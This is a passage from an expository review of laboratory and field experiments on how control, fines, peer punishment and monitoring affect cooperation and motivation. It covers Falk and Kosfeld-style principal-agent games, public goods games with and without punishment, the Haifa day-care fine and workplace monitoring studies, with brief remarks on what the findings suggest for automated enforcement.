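The figures for the minimum of 5 fit this account less well. The loss from control was 4.6 points with imaginary money, between the losses of 2.8 and 5.0 in the two paid Jena samples. It reached statistical significance probably because 57 agents made the hypothetical choice, nearly twice as many as in each paid sample. The evidence that what people say they would do in the game differs from what they actually do therefore comes mainly from the minimum of 10.

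Even so, surveys that ask people how they would react to enforcement, including Schmelz and Bowles's survey on climate policies, are a poor guide to how much conduct will worsen, though they can show which rules people dislike and why. The students may also have answered the questionnaire accurately, since it described jobs with a boss they would see every day, while the game put them with a stranger for a few minutes.

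### Resentment of control or gratitude for trust

Agents who give more when left free may be punishing principals who control them or rewarding principals who don't. Falk and Kosfeld took the first view in *Distrust* (2004), an early draft of their paper, where they wrote that a principal's distrust damages the agent's motivation. The original game can't distinguish these explanations because it only compares principals who impose a minimum with principals who choose not to.

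*The hidden benefits of abstaining from control* (Burdin, Halliday and Landini, 2018) compared the usual game with a version in which a neutral third person decided whether to impose the minimum. At the University of Massachusetts, 76 students played the usual game with a minimum of 10, and another 159 played the new version in groups of three. The third person received a flat 5 dollars, regardless of how much the agent gave.

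| Who decided on the minimum | Average gift, left free | Average gift, controlled | Gave less under control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal | 21.2 | 17.5 | 42% |
| A neutral third person | 12.9 | 18.0 | 4% |

Controlled agents gave about the same amount whoever had controlled them, but free agents gave much more when it was the principal who had left them free. Burdin and colleagues concluded that agents were rewarding trust. This fits the earlier experiments, in which gifts hardly varied between cities when there was a minimum of 5 but varied a great deal when there was no minimum. However, the evidence for the difference between free agents is not strong, because the result is only just statistically significant by the usual standard.

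The results fit less well with the theory that people react badly to control because it reduces their autonomy. An agent loses the same options whether the principal or an outsider removes them, yet only 2 of the 53 agents in the three-person game gave less under control. Scores on a standard psychological questionnaire about how much people value autonomy also did not predict who would react badly. But a restriction on how much money to give away may be too trivial to make anyone feel unfree, and people may feel differently about restrictions on their work or speech.

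In the experiment by Burdin and colleagues, principals who left agents free earned at least as much as those who imposed the minimum. When the third person made the decision, principals did clearly better if that person imposed the minimum. An automated system resembles the third person because it gains nothing from what people do. If Burdin and colleagues are right, a manager who hands checking over to software may avoid some resentment but will also lose the goodwill that comes from being able to check and choosing not to.

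People's reactions to a control also seem to depend on whether they consider it legitimate. Two economists, Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic, found that agents reacted less badly to a minimum when it was not aimed at one particular agent, and when it protected money that the principal already had. The first finding fits the prediction that people will resent software less if it checks everybody.

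### Strangers, screens and partners

Bruno Frey's argument that control does more harm in close relationships has held up fairly well in laboratory experiments. *Social Distance and Control Aversion* (Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2015) compared students who played in a laboratory, where they had at least seen one another arrive, with students from the same pool who played over the internet. Agents chose an effort level from 1 to 10, and the principal could require a minimum of 2 or 3. An agent who went from 1 to 3 gave up 3 points and earned the principal 28, so even a fairly selfish agent could choose to show goodwill or withhold it.

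Principals benefited from control both in the laboratory and on the internet, but control raised effort more on the internet. Students in the laboratory put in more effort voluntarily and reacted more negatively when the principal imposed a minimum. The difference lasted over repeated rounds with new partners, so surprise at a first encounter doesn't fully explain it. Principals didn't adjust to this difference and chose the strictest minimum most of the time in both settings.

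Dickinson and Villeval tested the same idea in 2008, using monitoring instead of a minimum. Agents worked at a real task after learning how likely the principal was to audit their output. Some pairs stayed anonymous and changed every round, while others met face to face beforehand and stayed together. According to Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer's summary, monitoring mostly made people work harder in both groups, but it also had a negative effect on output among the pairs who had met. Dickinson and Villeval found this negative effect only when monitoring rose above a certain threshold. The pairs who had met also had a reputation to keep up, so the experiment can't show that closeness alone caused the effect.

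Riener and Wiederhold, in *Team Building and Hidden Costs of Control*, avoided that problem by first creating a bond between partners and then having them play anonymously. Their experiment involved 456 people, mostly students, in Jena and Düsseldorf. In one group, pairs chatted online and then each partner decided how much of 50 points to put into a joint account. The account paid each partner twice the smaller of the two contributions, so both earned the most when each put in all 50. Members of the other group worked alone, moving sliders on a screen. Everyone then played a game like Falk and Kosfeld's, in which agents had 117 points and principals could impose a minimum of 6 or 21.

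| Minimum imposed | Average gift after working alone | Average gift after the shared task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 36.6 |
| 6 | 21.8 | 28.5 |
| 21 | 28.1 | 35.1 |

A minimum of 6 reduced gifts by 3.6 points among strangers and by 8.0 among people who had worked together. The difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, so it is suggestive at best, but two other findings are consistent with it. The stronger reaction came from pairs who had rated each other's conduct in the shared task as fair. And when Riener and Wiederhold gave agents a new partner after the shared task, those agents behaved much like the ones who had worked alone, so the bond was with a particular person.

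Expectations seem to explain part of the reaction. Agents who had worked with their principal put the chance of facing no minimum at about a third, compared with a fifth among strangers. Former partners gave less when control was stricter than they had expected, but strangers did not. Even under a minimum of 6, former partners gave slightly more than strangers who faced no minimum. Control reduced the goodwill that the shared task had created, but most of it remained.

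### From gifts to norms

In these games, the agent plays once with an anonymous stranger, so they have no reason to protect a reputation or train the other player. If they give less when controlled, that must reflect how they feel about the control. The games are therefore good evidence that some people respond badly to being controlled, even when the required minimum is far below what they would have given anyway.

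It is less clear that the games involve a norm. The agent's gift is closer to a favour than to following a rule that everyone accepts, since nobody tells the agent what to give and the players show little sign of agreeing on an amount. In Falk and Kosfeld's game, an equal split would require a gift of 40 points, far above the average gift in any of the paid samples. In Riener and Wiederhold's version, at most two agents chose the equal split at any level of control.

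How far these results carry over depends partly on whether a rule covers everything the norm requires. A compulsory minimum of 5 points leaves agents free to give 30, and the hidden costs arise because they stop doing so. Many workplaces are similar, since a contract can require eight hours' attendance but not enthusiasm. A ban on using a phone while driving, however, covers everything the norm requires, so a driver who resents camera enforcement has no extra effort to withdraw. Any damage would have to show up on roads without cameras, or in how the driver treats other rules.

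These games measure behaviour only while control is in force. This is true even of the repeated rounds in Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer's comparison of laboratory and internet, because agents met a new principal each time and that principal decided afresh whether to control them. An agent who gives a controlling principal 10 instead of 32 may be just as generous as before to the next person who leaves the choice open. The third-person experiment gives some reason to expect this, since it suggests that agents were responding to what a particular principal had done for them. The games also have no bystanders who could object to a mean gift, so they cannot show whether control weakens peer enforcement.

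*State Coercion and Control Aversion* (Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2020) uses Germany's division to study much longer exposure to control. In the study, 721 working people from East and West Germany played a repeated principal-agent game online. West Germans reacted badly to control more often than East Germans, but only among those born before 1980, who were old enough to have grown up under the two regimes. Older people who had moved between East and West still reacted like those in the part they came from.

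Living under constant surveillance apparently left people less bothered by control but no less willing to put in effort without it, since East and West Germans chose very similar effort when the principal imposed no minimum. On its own, this result is reassuring about how long-term monitoring affects people's own motivation. However, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer also cite research by Jacob and Tyrell, which found that areas of East Germany with more informers for the Stasi, the secret police, had lower election turnout, less involvement in organisations and fewer organ donations. These are correlations, and the areas may have differed in other ways. But voting and organ donation benefit people at large, and the experiment could easily miss a decline in such behaviour because it measured only giving to a single principal.

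## Laboratory experiments on punishment in groups and its removal

The principal-agent games end too early to show whether people recover their old generosity once control stops. Other experimenters have tested this with public goods games. They penalise low contributors for several rounds, then remove the penalty and let the same groups keep playing. Contributing in these games is also closer to following a norm than giving points to a principal is, because all the players benefit when everyone contributes.

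Contributions usually drop when the penalty goes, but the drop proves little by itself. Players who contributed only to avoid the penalty stop, and conditional cooperators who notice then cut back too, even if nobody's own motivation has changed. Contributions in public goods games also tend to fall from round to round when there has never been a penalty. Experimenters therefore need a control group that never faces punishment and plays the same number of rounds. Suppose the penalty ends after round $R$ and the game after round $T$. If $P_t$ is the average contribution in round $t$ among groups that had the penalty, and $N_t$ is the average among groups that never did, the lasting effect is

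$$\frac{1}{T-R}\sum_{t=R+1}^{T}(P_t - N_t).$$

A negative number means that the punished groups ended up less cooperative than they would have been without the penalty.

### A collapse in Georgia

Mekvabishvili (2023), in *Weak and Strong Formal Institutions in Resolving Social Dilemmas*, compared two automatic penalty systems in groups of four players, mostly from Tbilisi State University in Georgia. Each player received 20 points per round, and every point put in the common pot returned 0.375 points to each member. In the first ten rounds, the software had a 90% chance of inspecting each contribution. Under the strong system, an inspected player who had given less than 20 points had a 90% chance of losing twice the shortfall. Under the weak system, the chance of this penalty was 10%. Just before round 11, the players learned that the penalty was over, and they played ten more rounds without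 it.

A player gained 0.625 points by keeping a point instead of giving it. The expected penalty for keeping it was 1.62 points under the strong system ($2 \times 0.9 \times 0.9$) and 0.18 under the weak one, so a selfish player would have given everything under the strong system and nothing under the weak one.

| Penalty in rounds 1–10 | Average gift, rounds 1–10 | Average gift, rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
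| None | 14.1 | Did not play |
| Weak | 16.4 | 9.3 |
| Strong | 18.5 | 8.6 |

Both groups that had faced a penalty ended up far below 14.1, and Mekvabishvili concluded that weak and strong penalties crowd out people's own motivation to a similar extent. He suggests that players under a penalty cannot tell who would have cooperated without it, so they attribute everyone's cooperation to the penalty and expect others to stop cooperating when it is removed. He also cites an earlier experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer, in which cooperation was low after the experimenters removed a device that had made cooperating profitable. They wrote that people under such a device "don't have to flex their ethical muscles".

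This conclusion is undermined by the empty cell in the table, which is there because the control group stopped after ten rounds. Mekvabishvili had to compare that group's rounds 1 to 10 with the other groups' rounds 11 to 20, so some of the gap may reflect ten extra rounds of play. The timing of the falls gives his conclusion some support, since the control group's contributions held up well until a sharp fall in the last round, while the other groups' contributions fell as soon as the penalty ended. However, we don't know what the control group would have done in a second set of ten rounds.

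He also looked at players who had given at least half their points in eight or more of the first ten rounds. In round 11, with the penalty gone, 88% of them in the strong condition and 71% in the weak condition kept their contributions high, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden loss of motivation. Many may have cut back later because they saw others giving little, as conditional cooperators would in any group.

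Nobody in the weak condition ever paid a penalty. An average gift of 16.4 means that at least 110 of the roughly 650 decisions fell short of 20. If the software had made a separate random draw for each of these at the stated odds, it should have imposed about ten penalties, and the chance of none is well below one in 10,000. Perhaps the software did not work as described. Either way, these players experienced frequent inspection with no consequences, so their results are weak evidence on whether mild punishment does as much lasting harm as severe punishment.

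### A test with a proper control group

Mizuno and Shimizu (2023), in *Exploring Undermining Cooperation Effect of Punishment in Social Dilemma Contexts*, kept their control group playing to the end. They also pre-registered the experiment, publicly filing their hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data. They expected to find lasting harm.

Psychologists had been running removal experiments since 2006. According to Mizuno and Shimizu, these consistently showed that players trusted each other less after a penalty, but most showed no significant difference in how much they cooperated. The exception was a 2009 study by Chen, Pillutla and Yao, which found a large drop but involved rewards as well as punishment. Mizuno and Shimizu had already run one experiment and found no drop. Groups in that experiment played five rounds before the penalty was introduced, so they had seen one another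 cooperate voluntarily and may have expected this to resume once the penalty was removed. Mizuno and Shimizu therefore imposed the penalty from the first round in their new experiment, as Chen and colleagues had.

Two hundred students at a Japanese university played in groups of four, with 20 points each per round. In the punishment condition, anyone who gave fewer than 10 points in the first five rounds lost 12 points. The players then learned that the penalty was over and played five more rounds.

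| Condition | Average gift, rounds 1–5 | Average gift, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, then none | 14.12 | 7.67 |
| Never a penalty | 8.51 | 5.72 |

Contributions in the punishment condition fell by almost half once the penalty ended, to 7.67, but were still about two points higher than the control group's in the same rounds. This difference was not statistically significant. If Mizuno and Shimizu had made Mekvabishvili's comparison, they would have compared 7.67 with the 8.51 that the control group contributed in its first five rounds, and would have seemed to find some crowding out.

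Mizuno and Shimizu chose a sample large enough to detect only a large effect, but their null result still makes substantial net harm unlikely in this particular game. They estimated a gain, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about half a point to a gain of about four and a half. When they analysed each round separately, the formerly punished groups gave significantly more than the control group in the last round, but the other four comparisons after removal showed no clear difference.

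This result has two limitations. The control group gave only 28% of its points in the later rounds, compared with 50% in the study by Chen and colleagues, so there was less voluntary cooperation for a penalty to reduce. The result is also a net effect, which could hide opposite changes in different players. After five rounds of high contributions, some may have learned that one ought to contribute, and others that people do so only under threat.

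### Punishment with and without a stated norm

*Punish and Voice* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2013) tested whether what players say to each other affects how they behave after punishment ends. Groups of four in Spain played 30 rounds, and the rules differed between groups only in the middle ten. In those rounds, players in some groups could pay 1 point to take 3 from another member. In others, they could send a message saying how much one should contribute and choose one of three reasons, such as "in this way we are all better off". In a third set of groups, they could do both.

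| Available in rounds 11–20 | Average gift, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 6.25 | 10.65 | 3.75 |
| Messages | 8.33 | 9.90 | 5.05 |
| Both | 8.23 | 14.46 | 9.08 |

Groups that could both punish and state a norm gave more than twice as much in the last ten rounds as groups that could only punish. They also punished much less often. Andrighetto and colleagues argue that stating the norm along with a penalty makes the norm more prominent, and that when a penalty comes without words, people have to work out by trial and error what others want.

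No group went through all 30 rounds without either tool, so we cannot conclude from the 3.75 that punishment alone did lasting harm. The groups with only punishment were the least generous at the start, although the initial differences were not significant. Their contributions fell by 2.5 points from the first ten rounds to the last ten, less than the 3.3-point fall in the message groups. The groups with both tools are more informative, because contributions normally decline but theirs ended slightly above their starting level. Punishment can evidently leave cooperation intact if people also hear from each other what the rule is and why they should keep it.

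There is some evidence that effective enforcement also improves behaviour where it doesn't apply. Mekvabishvili describes an experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues in which people first played a public goods game with central punishment, then decided how much money to give someone else in a separate game without punishment. Those who had played under effective punishment gave more. Engl, Riedl and Weber also found that enforcing cooperation in one game improved behaviour in another. These results are relevant to a driver who leaves a road with cameras for one without them, although both games took place in the same experiment and probably felt more alike than driving and paying taxes do.

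### Outside rules and rules a group chooses

In 2000 the economists Juan Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis published an experiment in which villagers in rural Colombia decided how much firewood to gather from a shared forest. Some groups faced a limit set by outsiders, with a small chance of inspection and a fine. Others had no limit but could talk between rounds. The outside rule reduced gathering at first, but villagers under it gradually went back to acting in their own interest, and the groups that talked did better. A small fine worked better in Cardenas's other game, perhaps because villagers there were also told what level of use was best for the group.

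The firewood experiment compares a weak rule with conversation, so its results partly reflect how useful conversation is. Other researchers have kept the penalty the same and changed only who chose it. In an experiment by Tyran and Feld, which Mekvabishvili summarises, a mild penalty raised contributions more when players had voted for it than when the experimenters imposed it. Players also learned from a vote in favour that most of the group meant to cooperate, so they may have been responding to that as well as to having had a say.

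In *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) had 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives play a version of the public goods game in which one monitor per group could penalise the other members. F1000's blog post about the study, *Legitimate authority?* (2011), points out that these communities existed before the experiment. Some groups elected their monitor and others got one by lottery. The farmers responded more to an elected monitor's authority, which Baldassarri and Grossman attribute to legitimacy. Elections may also select people the others already respect, but a cooperative that elects its officers gets that benefit too.

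People will give up their power to punish if they can choose who receives it. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, let players transfer this power to one another. Ordinary peer punishment failed to overcome free riding, but groups that could transfer power sustained cooperation, because cooperators who didn't want to punish handed their power to members who did. In their review *Punishment*, Raihani and Bshary (2019) add that punishment promotes cooperation better when group members have to agree on it.

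Centralisation without that consent seems to achieve less. In *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment*, players had imperfect information about each other, and giving one player a monopoly on punishment ended the punishment of cooperators but did not increase cooperation. On this evidence, forum members should accept a filter's decisions more readily if they voted to install it than if the owner imposed it, though this is an extrapolation because the enforcers these players chose were human.

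None of these studies measured whether members still corrected each other after an outside enforcer had come and gone. *Conditional punishment* (Li, Molleman and van Dolder, 2020) provides a clue about what might affect this. It asked 999 people how much they would pay to punish a partner who had refused to cooperate, depending on how an unrelated group had behaved. Some punished more when cooperation was common, assigning an average of 1.6 penalty points if hardly anyone in the other group cooperated and 6.3 if nearly everyone did. Others copied the other group's level of punishment, going from 0.8 points when nobody there punished to 6.5 when punishment was at its maximum.

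An automated system could affect these two types of people in opposite ways. If it makes breaches rare, the people who punish more when cooperation is common should become stricter about the remaining breaches. But if members no longer see one another object, the people who copy others will stop objecting too.

### Who benefits from the penalty

People can respond differently to the same penalty depending on what they think the enforcer's motives are. Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (2022), in *Norm-Signalling Punishment*, ran a game for groups of three with 883 people in the United Kingdom. An agent chose between a communal project that paid everyone £8 and an exclusive project that paid £12 to the agent and one other player but only £6 to the third. Before the agent chose, a principal could attach to the exclusive project a £2 fee for each of the two players who gained from it. Even with the fee,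 the agent earned £10 from the exclusive project, more than the £8 from the communal one, so a selfish agent would ignore the threat.

In one version, the principal was the player left out and would benefit if the fee worked. In the other, a passive third person was left out, and the principal would lose money if the agent chose the communal project. Each agent stated what they would choose with the fee and without it.

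| Who benefits if the fee works | Chose communal project without fee | With fee | Fee won over | Fee put off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The principal | 47.2% | 47.9% | 14.1% | 13.4% |
| A third person | 38.5% | 55.4% | 20.9% | 4.1% |

When the principal stood to benefit, the fee appeared to have no overall effect because it won over and put off almost equal numbers of agents. Participants who judged the game before playing it also found the exclusive project more acceptable with this kind of fee. They rated the communal project 1.75 points more appropriate than the exclusive one on a five-point scale without the fee, but only 0.73 points more with it. The fee barely changed this gap when a third person stood to benefit.

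Nosenzo and colleagues conclude that people respond better to punishment that serves others. But the second principal in their experiment was also making a sacrifice, which may have impressed agents as much as the lack of self-interest did. Software doesn't benefit personally or give anything up, so people may judge an automated fine by the motives of whoever collects the money.

Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that people cooperated less when punishers openly profited. In their first experiment, 950 Americans each decided whether to keep $20 or split it equally with another player. About 58% split the money when there was no punisher and 59% when the punisher earned nothing by punishing, but only 49% did when the punisher received a bonus for punishing. Whether the punisher could take $5 or $10 made no difference.

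In a second experiment, people shared less when the punisher had a bonus, even though being selfish raised their risk of punishment slightly more than it did without one. Punishers with a bonus punished fair players more often (23% of the time, compared with 8% for punishers without a bonus), but they also punished selfish players more often (72% compared with 51%). Being selfish therefore added 49 percentage points to the risk of punishment with a bonus and 43 without one. People shared less from the first round with such a punisher, before they had any experience of being punished.

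Alam and Rai then programmed the game so that selfish players always lost $10 and fair players never lost anything. Sharing increased over eight rounds, but even with this accurate punishment, people who thought their punisher earned a bonus kept sharing less than those who thought the punisher did not. The gap all but disappeared only in a further experiment, when the rules made it impossible to punish a fair player and everyone knew this. For an automated system, the nearest equivalent would be a guarantee that it cannot penalise people who follow the rule, but an operator can't honestly give that guarantee if the software makes mistakes.

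The recipients, who stood to gain from sharing, did not anticipate these results. When Alam and Rai let 399 recipients choose their own conditions, 42.5% asked for a punisher with a bonus, more than chose either alternative. Most of those also asked for the larger penalty, though recipients earned almost 20% less under that combination than with no punisher.

Paying people to enforce norms can also weaken their motivation to do so. *Material Benefits Crowd Out Moralistic Punishment* (Rai, 2022), an earlier study of 1,495 Americans, found that offering a bonus for punishing unfairness nearly halved people's willingness to do it. They worried about looking greedy, but became willing again when the payment was large enough. This is Bénabou and Tirole's reputation effect applied to peer enforcement, and it suggests that offering small rewards for reporting breaches could discourage a platform's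 members from reporting them.

### How much depends on the setting

Nearly all these researchers tested one kind of group under one set of rules. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) tested how far such results apply to other settings by varying 14 features of the public goods game at once, including group size, the number of rounds, the cost of punishing and whether players could chat. They ran the resulting 360 conditions with 7,100 people recruited online. They paired each condition that allowed peer punishment with an otherwise identical one that did not.

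The researchers first ran 320 conditions once each to look for patterns, then ran 40 new conditions 8 to 12 times each to check those patterns. In the first set, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But it lowered the groups' earnings, because both the punisher and the punished lose money. On a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everybody contributes everything, average earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63. In the second set, they fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, and the difference was just short of statistical significance.

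The effect of punishment varied enormously around these averages. In the worst of the repeated settings, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40, and in the best it raised them from 0.63 to 0.81. Whether players could talk to each other predicted the outcome more than three times as well as any other feature, and punishment always worked better when they could. Longer games made punishment more effective only in groups that could talk. The cost of punishing and the size of the penalty, which economists have studied heavily, made almost no difference to the predictions.

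This helps explain why small experiments disagree. The groups in Mekvabishvili's experiment and in Mizuno and Shimizu's had four members who could not talk, and each experiment used a single penalty rule. They therefore covered only two of the many possible settings, and the effect of punishment can be positive in some settings and negative in others. Alsobay and colleagues did not remove the punishment partway through, and the punishers were other players rather than a central authority or an AI system, so there is no comparable evidence on how the effects of a penalty after its removal vary across settings.

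Alsobay and colleagues described 20 of the new settings to 53 academics and 500 members of the public, told them how groups had done without punishment, and asked them to predict how groups would do with it. The average forecast was hardly better than guessing the same figure every time, and the academics did no better than the public. A statistical model trained on the earlier games explained about half of the variation, and none of the 553 forecasters beat it.

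## Field experiments on fines, monitoring and workplace checks

Players in a public goods game know that researchers are watching, and they have often learned the rules less than an hour earlier. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied a more established rule, that parents should collect their children from day care on time, and tested what happens when a centre starts fining parents who are late. The study covered ten private centres in Haifa, Israel, all of which closed at 4 p.m. Before the study, parents who came late paid nothing, and a teacher stayed with the child.

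### A fine for late parents

For the first four weeks the centres only counted late pick-ups. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random posted notice of a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. At the time, a babysitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and the fine for illegal parking was 75 shekels. The six centres added the fines to the monthly bill, and the money went to the owner, not to the teacher who had stayed late. At the start of week 17 they cancelled the fine without explanation and kept counting for another four weeks. The other four centres never had a fine.

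| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–8 (fine) | Weeks 9–16 (fine) | Weeks 17–20 (fine cancelled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled at the six centres with the fine and stayed at that level after they cancelled it. The comparison group continued to the end, so the passing of time can't explain the result, though it might in Mekvabishvili's experiment in Georgia. Most parents still arrived on time. The six centres each had about 34 children and so roughly 170 pick-ups a week, which means late pick-ups rose from about 5% of the total to 11%.

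Gneezy and Rustichini's 1998 draft of *A Fine is a Price* lists a seventh centre with a fine, where late pick-ups changed little, averaging 6.25 a week before the fine, 6.3 during it and 5 afterwards. The published article omits this centre and explains in a footnote that two of the original twelve centres had incomplete records. Including it would lower the final average for the fined centres from 18.7 to 16.8, still more than double their initial average.

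It is much harder to say whether the parents had lost any motivation. Gneezy and Rustichini's best-known explanation is that they had, because the fine turned the teacher's patience from a kindness they shouldn't abuse into a service they could buy. This explains the rise in lateness, but it doesn't so easily explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed. For that, Gneezy and Rustichini had to add the assumption "once a commodity, always a commodity".

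Their other main explanation doesn't involve moral motivation. The parents' contract didn't mention lateness, so parents didn't know what a centre would do if they were late too often. Suppose some owners would expel the child, while milder owners would at most charge a small fine. Parents who can't tell which type of owner they have would be prudent to come late only occasionally. An owner who announces a fine of 10 shekels reveals that she is mild, and parents start coming late whenever it is worth 10 shekels to them. When she cancels the fine, they still know she is mild, so they keep coming late. Lateness also built up over three or four weeks, as it would if parents were cautiously testing what they could get away with. If this explanation is right, parents had been punctual out of caution, and the fine removed the uncertainty that made them cautious.

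Gneezy and Rustichini also mention a possibility between these two. Once one parent is late, the teacher has to stay anyway, so a second late parent barely inconveniences her. A considerate parent might therefore hurry when everyone else is punctual but not when several others are late. The fine could have moved a centre from the first situation to the second, which would then sustain itself even if the parents were as considerate as before.

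### Fines that reduced lateness

The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, got the opposite result when it began fining parents in January 2013 for collecting their children late from its 32 after-school centres. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013. The town had included parents in a working group to design the fine, and it justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff, not by the cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and in extreme cases the town could exclude a child.

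Deschamps and Pénin think these features protected the parents' own motivation and may even have strengthened it. That is plausible, but the threat of exclusion could explain the result by itself. Because of that threat, parents knew a fine was not the worst that could happen, while parents in Haifa had reason to think it was. The town also introduced all the measures at once and had no comparison group, so its figures cannot distinguish between these explanations. Lateness was a much smaller problem there to begin with, at about 0.6% of pick-ups.

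In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) tried to isolate one possible effect of fines, that people come to see a duty as something they can pay to avoid. Participants agreed to do a task and received their pay in advance. If they failed to do it, they kept the pay but left a partner with extra work. Some participants faced no fine for this, some owed the partner a low fine, and some owed a fine in proportion to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three groups because the fines made participants with a pro-social outlook less likely to do the task and self-interested ones more likely to do it.

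In a fourth group, the fine went to the experimenters instead of the partner, and it made pro-social participants more reliable. A fine paid to the person harmed looks like compensation, so paying it seems to settle the matter, while a fine paid to an outsider can only be a punishment. The parents in Haifa paid the owner of their children's day-care centre, which made it easy to see the fine as a charge for an extra service. A speeding driver pays the state rather than the people he endangered, so he may find it harder to think of the fine as a price.

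The Haifa result is therefore a poor guide to fines in general, and Gneezy and Rustichini themselves expected a large enough fine to reduce lateness. They found that a small fine, imposed without discussion where the consequences of a breach had been vague, can make breaches more common, and that cancelling the fine may not undo this.

### Effort that the check does not cover

Being late for a child breaks one simple rule, whereas most jobs involve several duties, of which an employer can check only some.

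For *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* (2013), Belot and Schröder hired 91 students for what looked like an ordinary research job. Each was offered €20 to take home 780 euro coins, worth €114.70, identify the value and country of origin of every coin, and return them the next day at a time they had chosen. For some students, nobody checked the work. Others knew that the researchers would check one of their four boxes and deduct €1 if it contained more than 10 mistakes. A third group would lose €15 for more than 2 mistakes.

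The small penalty did not improve the work, while the large one reduced mistakes by 40%. But under both penalties the share of students who came back late rose by 35%, although nobody had threatened to penalise lateness. About a tenth of the students stole coins, and monitoring made no detectable difference. With about 30 students per group, that is roughly three thieves in each, so only a very large change would have been detectable.

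The extra time needed for careful work cannot fully explain why the large penalty made students late, because the small penalty made them just as late without making them any more careful. Belot and Schröder conclude that the students were retaliating against the researchers for distrusting them, and chose the way that carried the least risk to themselves. Sloppy work could cost them money and theft is a crime, but there was no penalty for lateness. Lateness also affected the two researchers directly, since they ran the experiment themselves and had to wait. This is good evidence that the students resented a particular employer, but it gives no reason to think that they became less punctual with anyone else.

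Herz and Zihlmann (2025), in *Adverse effects of control?*, looked more closely at which workers and tasks suffer. They hired 693 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short jobs, without telling them the job was part of a study. Each worker went through 20 pictures of lacrosse matches, two of which were unreadable. For each picture, they said whether it was readable and, if it was, entered five pieces of information from it. The job paid $1 for about seven minutes, and the employer promised to accept all work, so a worker could have called every picture unreadable and still been paid.

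The workers then did a second set of 20. About half had the same terms as before. The others learned that a computer would count how many pictures they reported as unreadable, and that they would get nothing if they reported more than 8. Workers could easily get round this cap by calling a picture readable and typing in nonsense. Herz and Zihlmann chose a weak control on purpose, so that a gain in discipline would not hide any loss of goodwill.

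Workers without the cap got 0.8 fewer pictures right in the second set than in the first, and those with it got 1.5 fewer. By this comparison, the cap reduced correct work by 5.5%. The computer counted skipped pictures, and workers under the cap skipped about 0.3 fewer readable ones than the others. An employer who looked only at that count would have called the cap a success. But workers under the cap also made errors on about one more picture each, and most of these extra errors were on pictures they would otherwise have got right.

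Output fell by 20.5% on the hardest third of the pictures and by 8.3% on the middle third, and hardly changed on the easiest. These percentages exaggerate the difference between the hardest and middle thirds, because workers got few of the hardest pictures right to begin with. The average worker got about 0.26 fewer pictures right in the hardest third and 0.3 fewer in the middle third. The pattern matters most to employers who value difficult cases much more than easy ones, as a hospital or a software firm would.

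Herz and Zihlmann also recorded how hard each person worked on the first set of pictures, when nobody was checking, which most studies don't do. The cap cut output by 8.7% among workers who had spent more than the median time on that set, and made no significant difference among the rest. Two other signs of motivation gave weaker evidence of the same pattern. Output fell by 9.6% among workers who had reopened the instructions during the first set, against 4.2% among those who had not, and by 8.9% among workers who played or followed lacrosse, against 4.7% among those who did not. Neither difference between groups is statistically significant by the usual standard.

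So the people who had worked hardest without control were the ones who did less under it, much as generous agents cut their gifts most in Falk and Kosfeld's game. This comes closer than most studies to observing a loss of motivation. But the experiment had no third set without the cap, so the workers may have recovered as soon as the counting stopped. They may also have taken the cap as a sign that the employer cared about the number of unreadable reports and little about accuracy, and adjusted to what they thought the employer wanted. Herz and Zihlmann warn that people who join a firm with controls already in place may react differently from people who see them introduced.

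A computer did the checking in this experiment, so control can evidently lower the quality of work even when no supervisor looks at it. But a human employer chose to impose the cap, and nobody tested a human checker for comparison.

### Workers who need checking and workers who don't

Employers mostly monitor because it improves the behaviour they monitor, and field experiments generally find that it does. Herz and Zihlmann cite one study in which monitoring reduced theft by employees and another in which it raised performance on a task with a single measure of success. Daniel Nagin and three colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2002. A company varied how often it checked calls at some of its call centres. When it announced more checking, the number of suspected "bad calls", the measure of cheating, fell.

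However, a substantial number of callers did not cheat more when the company checked less. Nagin and colleagues also surveyed callers about their employer, with statements such as "The company cares about me", and got 156 responses. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, callers whose attitude to the company was below the median logged 79% more bad calls. People who feel well treated may need less monitoring, but a survey cannot show whether the attitude or the cheating came first, because people who cheat may also talk themselves into a low opinion of their employer.

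The call centre results show that monitoring deters some people from cheating and is unnecessary for others. They provide little evidence about whether monitoring had changed anyone's motivation, because the company only varied the intensity of a system that callers already knew. Callers who stayed honest under light checking had evidently kept some motivation despite being monitored before, but those who started cheating may have lost theirs under the monitoring or never had any.

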